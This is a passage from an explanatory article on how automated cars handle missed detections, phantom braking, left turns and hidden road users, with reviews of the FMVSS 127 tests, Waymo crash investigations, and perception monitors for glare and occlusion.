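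A car can also avoid a collision by steering. In a nuScenes recording, BEVFusion missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 labelled frames (about 19 seconds), and the braking demand reached the cap of 10 m/s². A gentle swerve, with a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s², would have been enough to avoid the vehicle. But the calculation doesn't account for whether there was room beside the car, and without that room the driver would have had to brake.

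Kaul and colleagues warn that their measures can't replace closed-loop tests, in which the software drives. They recommend using the measures to pick out failures that deserve a closer look, not to certify a system as safe. A car can't calculate them on the road because they require the true position of the object the detector missed. All three detectors used lidar, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a camera facing the sun would perform.

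### The cost of braking for nothing

A car that brakes on weak evidence, like the one with the low confidence threshold, sometimes brakes when it doesn't need to, which drivers call phantom braking. The risk of a rear-end crash depends largely on how much speed the car loses. If a following driver copies the braking after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost times the delay. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a phantom slowdown of 3 metres a second (11 km/h) shrinks the gap by 4.5 metres, and a phantom stop from 50 km/h shrinks it by 21 metres. A driver following one second behind at 50 km/h has a gap of only 13.9 metres, so they have to brake harder than the car in front to avoid hitting it.

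Kaul and colleagues' second measure, False Speed Reduction, multiplies the duration of a false detection by the average braking it would require. On nuScenes, one detector reported a non-existent object 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but it added up to a speed reduction of 7.2 m/s, almost the car's entire speed of about 8 m/s. Accounting for duration also changed the ranking of the detectors. The lidar detector AB3DMOT produced fewer false car detections than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but they lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total.

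The best-known real case is the US investigation of phantom braking in Teslas. NHTSA opened it in 2022, covering nearly 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars, after around 300 complaints from owners whose cars had slowed unexpectedly while using driver assistance. Mint (2026), citing Reuters, reports that NHTSA has since closed it. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the closure. NHTSA also concluded that the braking generally did not make cars leave their lanes or create a significant risk of rear-end collisions.

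That second reason fits the arithmetic above, since a brief slowdown uses only a few metres of the gap. The complaint counts are weaker evidence. Owners may stop reporting a fault they have grown used to, and nobody files a complaint when the software misses a pedestrian and nothing happens. So the counts can't show whether Tesla improved the detector or made the car less willing to brake, which would have reduced phantom braking but caused more missed detections.

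The software can also brake partially. Suppose that during the two seconds of misses in the scene with the van, the pedestrian's score is too low for a detection but high enough to make the car slow gently, at 1 m/s². When the detector confirms the pedestrian, the car is doing 43 km/h and is 14.2 metres away. It now has to brake at 6.6 m/s² instead of 12 to stop in time, which is possible on a dry road. If the object turns out to be a litter bin, the car has lost 7 km/h. This works only if the detector produces at least a weak score. When glare has completely removed the pedestrian from the image, the software needs another reason to slow the car, such as the glare itself.

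### What the US braking standard tests

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, includes a test with a parked-car scene much like the one here, but not in a low sun. The standard covers vehicles of up to 4,536 kilograms, and in each collision test the car must avoid touching the dummy or the target vehicle. The text is published as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

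Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux on the road surface, which even a dull day provides. But testers must not drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and less than 25 degrees to the side of the car's direction. The scene with the van is well within this exclusion. The exclusion also limits what manufacturers must build, because the standard requires the braking system to work under the test conditions, which leave out the low sun.

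The gap is substantial in winter. In Seattle in late December, the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon for more than half of daylight hours, though a car faces it for only part of that time. The tests also have other favourable conditions. There is no rain or fog, nothing covers the sensors, and the track is dry, with a friction coefficient of 1.02, which allows braking of about 10 m/s². A car can therefore pass every test and still be unable to stop in time on a wet road after the same number of missed frames.

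The test with parked cars uses a child dummy. Two target cars are parked one behind the other on the right, one metre apart, with their sides at least 2.2 metres from the centre of the test car's path. The dummy starts 4 metres to the right of that centre line and crosses at 5 km/h, one metre beyond the front of the further parked car. If the test car didn't brake, the middle of its front would hit the dummy. The test car approaches at any speed from 10 to 50 km/h, and nobody touches the brake pedal.

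The child comes into view roughly level with the sides of the parked cars and takes about 1.6 seconds to reach the middle of the car's path. At 50 km/h and with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car must brake at about 5.4 m/s² if the software detects the child immediately. If the car can brake at 8 to 10 m/s², the software can fail to detect the child for four or five frames and the car can still stop in time. This margin is much smaller than the 17 frames available for a pedestrian who is visible from 40 metres.

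However, the standard tests only brief occlusion. In its test with a stationary pedestrian, the dummy is fully visible, so no test covers someone who stands half hidden behind a van while the car approaches for two seconds.

FMVSS 127 also tests for phantom braking at 80 km/h, when the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks and when it drives between two parked cars. In both tests, the car must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's own, so gentle precautionary braking at 1 m/s² would pass. With only two scenarios, a manufacturer could tune its software to pass both and still have the car brake for lens flare.

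NHTSA adopted the standard in May 2024. Later that year, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test with the hidden child. In the version of the regulations current to 6 August 2026, the standard applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers and for companies that complete or alter vehicles. That date may still change. Hulshof (2026), an engineer at VBOX Automotive, which sells equipment for this kind of test, reports in *FMVSS 127* that a lawsuit over the standard was before a federal appeals court in early 2026, although the deadline had not moved.

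### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in circumstances much like the test with the hidden child. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a clear morning and a dry road. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV, the next vehicle in the queue. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, after she had crossed most of its width. She reported minor injuries.

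According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. This speed is Waymo's own figure, as the NTSB has not yet given one. Waymo adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

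If the car braked at a constant 8 m/s², it slowed from 17 to 6 mph over about 3.2 metres and needed another 45 centimetres to stop. At 17 mph, the car travels that distance in 0.06 seconds, so one missed frame could have made the difference between a near miss and a collision. On the same assumption, the human driver in Waymo's model brakes only about a quarter of a second later than the car did.

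Waymo's comparison is a fair measure of reaction, and a fully attentive driver is a harder standard than an average one. But it starts both drivers at 17 mph, and a careful person might have driven more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school. With the same warning and braking, a car at 15 mph would have stopped before the point of impact. The speed limit was 15 mph in the school zone, which ended about 12 metres before the crash site, and 25 mph beyond it. The NTSB account doesn't give the car's speed inside the zone.

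Waymo's January post doesn't name the driver model it used, but it was probably NIEON, the company's established model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. Waymo (2026) explains that NIEON focuses on when a human might react to a threat. A newer model, which the company developed with the Dutch university TU Delft and announced in June 2026, can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Waymo could use it to estimate how fast a careful driver would have approached the queue, but the announcement contains no new figure for Santa Monica. Outsiders would need the video and the model's inputs to check the 14 mph figure, and the January post included neither.

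NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating the crash. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency will examine whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby, whether Waymo's cars keep to the speed limits around schools, and what the car did after the impact. The document mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and places the girl behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. Either scene would have given a careful driver reason to slow down.

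The NTSB is still determining the probable cause and plans to issue safety recommendations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a later report on a separate inquiry, mentions NHTSA's January investigation but gives no outcome.

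## Why turning at a junction is more exposed to missed detections

A car approaching the pedestrian by the van brakes when its software detects the pedestrian. A car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic moves off when its software detects nobody. If the detector misses an oncoming motorcycle, the car may start a turn that it would otherwise have postponed. Of the 21 driving tasks classified in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), the left turn without its own green arrow has the highest safety load. The car has to judge a gap in the oncoming traffic and watch for people on the crossings at the same time. (All examples here assume driving on the right.)

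### When nothing detected means go

The argument that turning is more exposed has four steps:

1. A car waiting to turn is safe from oncoming traffic as long as it stays where it is.
2. The planner starts the turn when no track conflicts with the planned path.
3. An oncoming motorcycle that the detector misses for long enough has no track.
4. The planner therefore starts the turn in front of the motorcycle, as it would on an empty road.

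On a straight road, the car is already heading for the pedestrian, and missed detections delay its braking. At a junction, the pedestrian is not in danger until a missed detection lets the car drive on.

Waiting adds to the risk because the planner checks the road with every frame and starts the turn as soon as the road appears clear. Suppose the detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing any given oncoming vehicle for long enough to trigger the turn. If ten vehicles pass while the car waits, the chance of starting the turn wrongly is about 1%. Salay and colleagues calculated how many misses it takes to create a danger when the car should be braking. They did not calculate this for the left turn, but they expect the number to fall as the oncoming vehicle's speed rises.

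One objection is that a well-designed planner requires positive evidence of free space, rather than treating a lack of detections as a clear road. It waits if the grid marks part of the road as unknown. This handles full occlusion well, because the software can work out that it has no view behind a truck. It also works fairly well with lidar, because a pulse that returns from the road surface shows that nothing solid was in the way.

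A camera-only system infers free space from the same pixels in which its detector missed the motorcycle. Distant road covers few pixels. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10-metre stretch about 83 metres away is only 2 pixels high. Glare that hides the motorcycle can easily make that stretch look like empty road.

A waiting car has the advantage that it can collect more evidence with little downside. The planner could require five clear frames in a row, which takes half a second. That would prevent a turn triggered by a very short run of misses. But if miss runs last five frames on average, as in the earlier Markov example, 41% of them last at least that long.

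### How far ahead the road must be clear

The accepted gap is the shortest time before the next oncoming vehicle arrives that still lets the planner start the turn:

accepted gap = reaction time + crossing time + margin

Suppose the car waits to turn with its front 3 metres from the oncoming lane. It must travel those 3 metres, then 5 metres across the lane on a slanting path, and another 5 metres before its rear is out, for a total of 13 metres. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) gives an average acceleration of 1.46 m/s² for human drivers making such turns. From a standstill, the crossing takes √(2 × 13 ÷ 1.46) = 4.2 seconds. Adding a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a margin of 1.5 seconds gives an accepted gap of 6 seconds.

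Road designers make a similar calculation. An earlier edition of the National Academies guidelines sets the sight distance at a junction equal to the distance main-road traffic covers during the gap. The Texas Department of Transportation's *13.5.6 Case F-Left turns from the major road* assumes that the car starts from a standstill, because a car that keeps rolling needs less sight distance.

In 6 seconds, a motorcycle at 50 km/h covers 83 metres, so the detector must find it reliably at that distance. A motorcycle with its rider is about 1.5 metres tall and 0.8 metres wide. The height in pixels is the focal length times the real height, divided by the distance. For the same camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this gives:

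| Oncoming speed | Distance covered in 6 s | Height in image | Width in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 50 m | 30 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 83 m | 18 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 70 km/h | 117 m | 13 pixels | 7 pixels |

Once the software detects the motorcycle, the planner still needs its speed. At 83 metres, if the box around the motorcycle is one pixel too short, the distance estimated from the box's height is off by nearly 5 metres. A speed calculated from two such distances, one second apart, would have a typical error of about 23 km/h. Real software uses more frames and other cues, but a faint, flickering detection provides little information for estimating speed.

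Human drivers can turn into short gaps without crashing partly because other drivers slow down for them. When drivers turned into gaps of less than 10 seconds, oncoming vehicles slowed by a median of 31%, according to the National Academies guidelines. An automated car that fails to detect a motorcycle may likewise depend on the rider to brake.

### What changes once the car is moving

If the car starts to turn because the detector has missed the motorcycle, it can still stop short of the oncoming lane as long as the detector finds the motorcycle within about 1.6 seconds, or 16 frames, of the start. This assumes that the car can brake at 8 m/s² and the software reacts within 0.3 seconds. Waiting closer to the lane makes the turn quicker but leaves less time for detection. If the front of the car is only half a metre from the lane, that time falls to about 0.5 seconds, or 5 frames.

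After that, braking may be the wrong response. Suppose the motorcycle is 4 seconds away when the car starts from the 3-metre position, and the detector finds it 2.5 seconds later, when it is 21 metres away. If the car brakes hard, it stops with its front about 3.5 metres along its 5-metre path across the lane, blocking most of the lane. If it keeps accelerating as before, its rear leaves the lane 0.2 seconds after the motorcycle arrives. Even at 3 m/s², the car clears the lane only at about the moment the motorcycle arrives. The rider could have seen the car enter the lane from 28 metres away, but with a reaction time of one second would have to brake at 6.9 m/s².

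The camera's view also changes quickly during a turn. A car that turns through 90 degrees in about 4.5 seconds rotates by 2 degrees per frame, about 20 times the shift of the van's edge in the earlier straight approach from 40 metres. This rotation may end a miss run caused by glare, by moving the sun out of the image, but it can also start one. For example, a car heading north late in the afternoon faces the setting sun when it turns left. If its front camera has an image 1,920 pixels wide, it covers 44 degrees to each side, so the sun enters the image when the car has turned about 46 degrees. By then the car is probably in the oncoming lane, and the people on the crossing ahead are in front of the sun. If the exposure takes three frames to adjust, the car turns another 6 degrees before the image is usable.

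A vehicle waiting to turn left from the opposite direction can also block the camera's view of the oncoming lane. Another National Academies report found that this can happen even when the two turning lanes are only 0.3 to 1.5 metres out of line. Moving forward lets the camera see past the first vehicle, but the next one in the queue may then block the view.

### Turning across a pedestrian crossing or a cycle lane

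People on a crossing are much closer than oncoming traffic, but the turning car is slower, so it can recover from more missed frames. At 15 km/h and 8 metres from a pedestrian, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can fail to detect the pedestrian for about 1.4 seconds and still stop in time. This is close to the ordinary braking problem, except that stopping can leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic. If the crossing begins 3 metres beyond the oncoming lane and the car is 5 metres long, its rear stays in the lane while it waits for the pedestrian. The planner therefore has to check the crossing before it accepts a gap in the traffic, when the crossing may be at the edge of the front camera's image or outside it.

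In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track to test how the open-source driving software Autoware responds to people crossing the road. Autoware had no collisions in 50 test cases with a marked crossing, but 79% of runs without one ended in a collision. Although the paper doesn't present these as turning tests, they suggest that good behaviour at marked crossings is weak evidence of how driving software will respond to people who cross a side street a few metres further along.

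Turning right across a cycle lane also depends on accepting a gap. The cyclist approaches from behind, and the car turns because its software detects nobody. If the car needs 3 seconds to clear the lane, a cyclist at 25 km/h covers 21 metres in that time. A rear-facing side camera has to detect the cyclist at that distance, possibly through a row of parked cars. Here, glare is a problem when the car is driving away from a low sun, which shines into its rear-facing cameras.

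### Planning for road users the car can't see

The usual way to allow for completely hidden road users has five steps:

1. Mark every area from which a road user could come and which the sensors can't see.
2. Assume a road user at the edge of each such area, moving as fast as is plausible.
3. Calculate everywhere this road user could be over the next few seconds.
4. Accept a manoeuvre only if the car can still stop before it reaches any of those positions.
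5. Repeat with each new image, and rule out positions that the sensors have since shown to be empty.

*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls these assumed road users "phantom vehicles". It warns that working out all their possible positions at busy city junctions takes a lot of computing.

Step 4 in effect limits the car's speed by how far it can see, because the required deceleration must stay within what the brakes can deliver. For a stationary hazard at the end of 5 metres of visible road, the limit is 25 km/h, given a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 8 m/s². If the hazard is moving towards the car, it uses up part of that distance, so the car has to go slower.

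*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) compares three planners in a simple simulation of a car driving over the crest of a hill. The visible distance shrinks from 50 to 15 metres, and the car has a target speed of 54 km/h and a maximum braking rate of 5 m/s². With a planner that ignored hidden vehicles, the car couldn't stop in time for a stationary vehicle behind the crest. Adding a safety check prevented the collision, but the car braked hard at the last moment even when the road was empty, then sped up until the check intervened again. The third planner accounted for the hidden vehicle from the start, so the car slowed early and smoothly and could still stop.

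When a waiting car can't see far enough, it can edge forward to get a better view. Suppose it stands in a side street, and the near end of a parked van on the main road is 5 metres to the left of the camera. If the camera is y metres short of the line along the van's traffic-facing side, it can see the middle of the nearest lane, 1.75 metres beyond that line, up to a distance of

5 × (y + 1.75) ÷ y metres

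The camera sees only 9 metres along the lane from 2 metres back, and 22 metres from half a metre back. To see 83 metres, it has to be within 11 centimetres of the line. If the front bumper is 2 metres ahead of the camera, the car then sticks almost 1.9 metres into the lane. Edging forward therefore works only if the car moves slowly enough for others to see it and stop or go round it. A camera or radar in the front corner of the car avoids most of the problem.

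These methods protect against hidden road users, but not against visible ones that the detector misses. Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car correctly detects and tracks everything in its line of sight. This assumption fails when the detector misses a half-hidden pedestrian or a motorcycle in front of a low sun. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a small margin of the visible area as if it were hidden. The same idea could extend to glare, but only if the software can identify the washed-out parts of the image. The planner would then assume that a road user might be behind each one.

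### What the caution costs

A planner that allows for every possible road user drives slowly or doesn't drive at all. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this slowdown by inserting hidden road users into recorded traffic and running different planners through it in simulation. The table covers encounters in which the team's search found no safe manoeuvre once the road user became visible, but did find one if the car could see them earlier. The distance is how far the car typically travelled in 4 seconds when nobody was hidden there.

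| Hidden road user | Planner | Collisions | Distance in 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Responds only to what it sees | 100% | 40.9 m |
| Pedestrian | Drives slower everywhere | 11.6% | 23.9 m |
| Pedestrian | Assumes hidden road users | 23.7% | 17.1 m |
| Cyclist | Responds only to what it sees | 100% | 42.8 m |
| Cyclist | Drives slower everywhere | 21.2% | 24.1 m |
| Cyclist | Assumes hidden road users | 32.6% | 20.8 m |
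| Vehicle | Responds only to what it sees | 100% | 62.7 m |
| Vehicle | Drives slower everywhere | 11.1% | 36.7 m |
| Vehicle | Assumes hidden road users | 16.0% | 49.3 m |

The 100% figures mostly reflect how the team chose the encounters, since the first planner drives much like the car they used to select them. The comparison between the other two planners is more informative. With pedestrians and cyclists, driving slower was both safer and quicker than assuming hidden road users. The assumption was worthwhile only with vehicles, because the car kept much more of its speed and had only a few more collisions. Each type of road user had only 31 to 61 tests, and the result depends on how this planner modelled hidden road users.

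More time to react doesn't help every planner. When Ma and colleagues made a cyclist visible 3 seconds before the conflict instead of 1 second, one rule-based planner's collisions fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, but LatentDriver, a planner trained on driving data, collided more often. With the 1-second warning, LatentDriver had often passed the conflict point before the cyclist arrived, apparently by chance rather than by reacting. The cyclist also moved more slowly in the 3-second version, so the warning wasn't the only difference. Training LatentDriver on examples of safe avoidance cut its collisions from 78% to 24%, compared with the same amount of training on ordinary driving. But the distance it covered in 8 seconds without a hidden road user fell from 71 to 58 metres.

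Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, simulated a car that crosses a junction while pedestrians walk out from behind a parked truck. Their own controller estimates the probability of a collision and slows only when that exceeds a set limit. These are the results for a car that starts 120 metres away at 22 km/h:

| Controller | Runs without collision | Travel time |
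|---|---|---|
| Limits the estimated risk | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Brakes whenever any risk exists | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Always stops at the junction | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Plans for the worst hidden pedestrian | 90% | 29.2 s |
| TransFuser (trained on driving data) | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Holds a set speed | 74% | 9.3 s |

From another starting position, braking at any risk took 55.5 seconds, and limiting the estimated risk took 26.9 seconds. The ranking is plausible, but 98% without a collision means one collision in 50 runs, and a sample that small can't rule out a true collision rate of 10%. Wang and colleagues' controller also benefited from risk estimates based on the same pattern of pedestrian arrivals as the test, and nobody knows that pattern so exactly on a real street.

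The newest results on left turns across oncoming traffic show that software can be both overcautious and unsafe. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Autoware collided in 2.6% of left-turn runs and 32% of right-turn runs. In the left-turn test, they rated its behaviour before entering the conflict area as "ultra-conservative" in 66% of runs and "aggressive" in 10%. They chose the test cases to include many risky ones, so 2.6% isn't a rate to expect on the road. They also studied decisions rather than missed detections.

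Hesitation can also end in a standstill. In the simulated left turns in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), one planner got stuck because it couldn't determine whether the oncoming driver would yield, and another waited longer than it had to. The paper's own planner moves forward a little to test how the other driver responds. It had no collisions in 20 runs and got stuck in one. But if the detector has missed a motorcyclist, the planner can't detect the rider's response.

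### The San Francisco cyclist collision

On 6 February 2024, a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had been riding behind a truck. The cyclist was turning left and the car was going straight, but the decision to enter the junction was the same kind as in a turn. The car went ahead because its software had detected nothing in conflict with its path.

According to Waymo's report to the regulator NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo car was heading west at 2:34 pm, in clear weather, when it stopped at a junction with stop signs on all four approaches. An eastbound delivery truck had arrived first and was already in the middle of the junction when it was the Waymo car's turn to go. As the car passed the rear of the truck, a cyclist became visible, already making a sharp left turn across the car's path. Waymo says the cyclist had entered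 the junction without stopping or yielding. The car braked hard but hit the cyclist, who reported minor injuries.

Reuters corrected its early report, *Waymo robotaxi accident with San Francisco cyclist draws regulatory review* (2024), to say that the cyclist had turned, not the truck. Glare is an unlikely cause, because the sun was nearly 30 degrees above the horizon and well to the left of the car's direction of travel, and the car had lidar and radar as well as cameras.

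Waymo's two accounts differ slightly on when the cyclist was visible. Its report to NHTSA describes a hidden cyclist who "became visible" as the car passed the truck. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo said that the car braked when the cyclist became "fully visible". Part of the cyclist may therefore have been in view earlier, and the software may have missed it for one or more frames. Neither account gives the distance or time between first sight and impact. Waymo wrote the NHTSA report itself, so it is not a finding by the agency.

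At the speed listed in the report, 11 mph (18 km/h), and with the same assumptions about reaction and braking as before, the car needs 3 metres to stop, and each missed frame adds half a metre. At 5 mph (8 km/h), it needs 1 metre. If the car had entered more slowly, or had waited a second or two for the truck to stop blocking its view, it would probably have avoided the cyclist or hit them more gently. Driving this way would cause a similar delay every time a large vehicle came the other way at a stop sign.

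Planning for a hidden road user behind the truck would have helped only if the planner had allowed for one who might not yield. Nyberg and colleagues, who cite this collision as a reason for their work, guarantee safety only against hidden road users who obey the traffic rules. A planner built on that assumption could have predicted that the cyclist would stop at the sign and let the Waymo car go first. A planner that assumes anyone may emerge from behind any truck without yielding has to slow down at nearly every busy junction. Nyberg and colleagues list two similar Waymo collisions, one in San Francisco in October 2023 with a car hidden by a city bus, and one in Phoenix in April 2024 with a left-turning vehicle hidden by an SUV.

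## Automatic checks on whether the cameras can see

A planner can slow down for somebody who might be behind a truck because the software can work out that the truck blocks its view. Glare has no clear outline that would let the software work out what is hidden. If a low sun washes out a pedestrian in the camera image, the planner treats that patch of road as empty unless another system in the car detects the problem, which is the job of a perception monitor.

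A monitor's input can be the camera image, the detector's boxes over several frames, values from inside the detector's network, or data from another sensor. It usually decides whether to raise an alarm, though *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) aims to estimate how badly camera and radar data have degraded. Monitors also differ in whether they check for poor images or for people the detector has missed. A detector can miss someone even when the image is good, for example when a van hides half a pedestrian in good light.

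The braking calculation sets the monitor's deadline. At 50 km/h on a dry road, with the pedestrian 40 metres away, the car can fail to detect the pedestrian in 17 frames and still stop in time. An alarm after that comes too late, even if the car brakes as hard as it can.

### Why missed objects are hard to monitor

Other software can examine the box that a false detection produces, but a missed detection produces no box to examine. The detector's output for a road with an undetected pedestrian is therefore the same as its output for an empty road.

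Low confidence scores are not a reliable warning either, as Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) found in *TRIM*. They measured how often a monitor gives a higher suspicion score to a frame with a missed object than to a frame without one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and a perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that treated low confidence as suspicious scored 0.436, worse than guessing. This is probably because detectors miss more objects in crowded scenes, where at least one other object usually gets a high confidence score. In the example, the parked van might get a score of 0.95 while the pedestrian beside it gets no box at all.

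A monitor therefore needs indirect evidence, such as a poor image, a track that vanishes, an unusual pattern inside the network, or an object that only another sensor detects.

### Checks on the image

The simplest check counts saturated pixels and raises an alarm when their share exceeds, say, 5%. But the visible half of the pedestrian covers only about 170 pixels at 40 metres, less than one in 10,000 of a 1,920 × 1,080 image. A small saturated patch at road level can hide all of them, while a large one in the sky may be harmless, so the planner also needs the location of the glare.

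Glare segmentation marks the parts of an image affected by glare. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a detector for car cameras that converts the image's colours, selects bright regions with a threshold adapted to the image, filters them by shape and groups them into blobs. The detector also uses a trained neural network. The images used for it include reflections from wet roads, which can hide lane markings.

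Esfahani and Wang trained a network on 200 images from the web in which people had marked the glare. Since glare tends to be bright, colourless and low in contrast, they combined these three properties into an extra image for the network. Given both images, the network found 76% of the glare area on average, but only 45% of the area it marked was glare. Other things, such as a sunlit white van, can have the same three properties. The experiment dates from 2021 and used few images, so a current network would probably do better.

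The car can also predict glare without using the image. Esfahani and Wang describe earlier work that located the sun in the image from its position in the sky, the car's heading and the slope of the road. This method can't detect reflections, but it works before the sun enters the image.

Image checks detect saturation well. They are less reliable at detecting faint stray light, which may hide a pedestrian in a dark coat without making the whole image look poor. They can't detect partial occlusion, because in good light an image of a pedestrian partly hidden by a van is still sharp and well exposed.

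### The fuzzy-logic monitor

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, try to learn which conditions make a detector unreliable. Their monitor uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can belong to a group to any degree between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on labelled images and record whether it missed an object in each.
2. Describe each image by its weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and clearness, and by whether it is blurry or low in contrast.
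3. Gather similar descriptions into groups, each with a typical example.
4. Learn a rule for each group that links conditions like the example to reliable or unreliable detection.
5. While driving, compare the present conditions with the examples and apply the rules.

The degree to which an image belongs to a group is

membership = 1 ÷ (1 + d² ÷ σ²)

where d is the distance between the image's description and the typical example, and σ measures the spread of the group. An image one spread away has a membership of 0.5, and one three spreads away has 0.1.

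Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 images from BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes, using the detector YOLOv5x6. It formed ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection, clear nights on city streets with very dark images and overcast days on city streets. The rules are easy to read, and each group comes with a picture, so an engineer can check whether they make sense. The night rule makes sense, but the overcast rule is odder because soft light is usually good for cameras. Busy streets may be the real cause.

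The team then excluded the conditions of these two groups from the detector's permitted use and tested the monitor on the remaining images, 87% of a separate set of 2,626. They counted a miss as hazardous if the detector overlooked a car directly ahead, as in the stopped-car example of Salay and colleagues. For comparison, they trained three other types of monitor on the same data and added one that raised alarms at random. The share of hazardous misses caught follows from their published scores:

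| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with an unnecessary alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes (simple statistics) | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy logic | 0% | 3% |

A monitor that raises alarms at random in 77% of images should catch about 77% of the misses, so even the neural network did little better than chance. The fuzzy monitor rarely raised an unnecessary alarm, but it caught no hazardous misses. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which claims that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the other monitors did. But the test included only about a dozen hazardous misses, too few to reliably show a small benefit.

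After Salvi and colleagues excluded the bad conditions, the detector missed at least one object in about 41% of the remaining images, and the fuzzy monitor caught only about 4% of those cases. These figures weaken their argument that the exclusions left little room for improvement.

None of the monitor's inputs measures glare or occlusion directly. An image of a dark street with a blinding sun can have ordinary average brightness, and two images of the same street in the same light get almost the same description even if a van hides half of a pedestrian in one of them. The method seems more useful for deciding in advance where a detector may operate than for raising alarms on the road.

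### Checks over time

Objects don't normally disappear and reappear within moments, so a monitor can flag detections that do. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that raises an alarm when an object appears, disappears and reappears within a set time. The researchers applied the rule to night-time street video and checked 50 of the alarms by hand. The detector had made a mistake in 96% of them. The alarms were therefore reliable, but the check didn't measure what share of all misses the rule caught.

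The rule also reacts late. In the ten-frame example from the first section, with a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the pedestrian in frames 4 to 8. The alarm comes in frame 9, when the detector has already found the pedestrian again.

Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after something else. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) do this in *PerceMon*. If the software reports an object with a confidence above 0.8 and the object is well away from the edges of the image, their rule requires the same object to appear in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. The edge condition prevents alarms for objects that have just come into view from the side.

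But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also appears suddenly in the middle of the image, so a correct first detection can break the rule. Balakrishnan and colleagues simulated a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly crossing the road. They reported only that the calculations took under a millisecond with ten objects, not how many misses the rules caught.

Other rules limit where an object may come back into view. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), for example, an object that leaves the image on the right may reappear only from the right during the next second. The paper's monitoring tool also flagged three frames labelled "largely occluded" as inconsistently annotated, so such rules can also reveal possible labelling mistakes.

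A rule can help during a run of missed detections only if it reacts when a track vanishes and no image edge or obstacle explains why. Such a rule can catch glare that sweeps over a pedestrian the detector had already found, but it can't react to a pedestrian the detector has never found. The same limit applies to checks that learn which box sizes are normal in each part of the image, which the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) covers. These checks can expose a false box, but they can't expose a missed pedestrian because there is no box to check.

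### Networks that predict a miss

Another network can learn to recognise when the detector tends to fail. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compare two summaries of the same image, one from inside the detector YOLOv8 and one from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Training makes the summaries similar when the detector found everyone in the image and dissimilar when it missed someone. The monitor rejects an image if its two summaries differ too much.

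In a test on everyday photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people overall. With the monitor set to reject 5% of the images in which nobody was missed, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Anyone missed in a rejected image is still undetected, so the benefit depends on what the car does after the monitor rejects an image.

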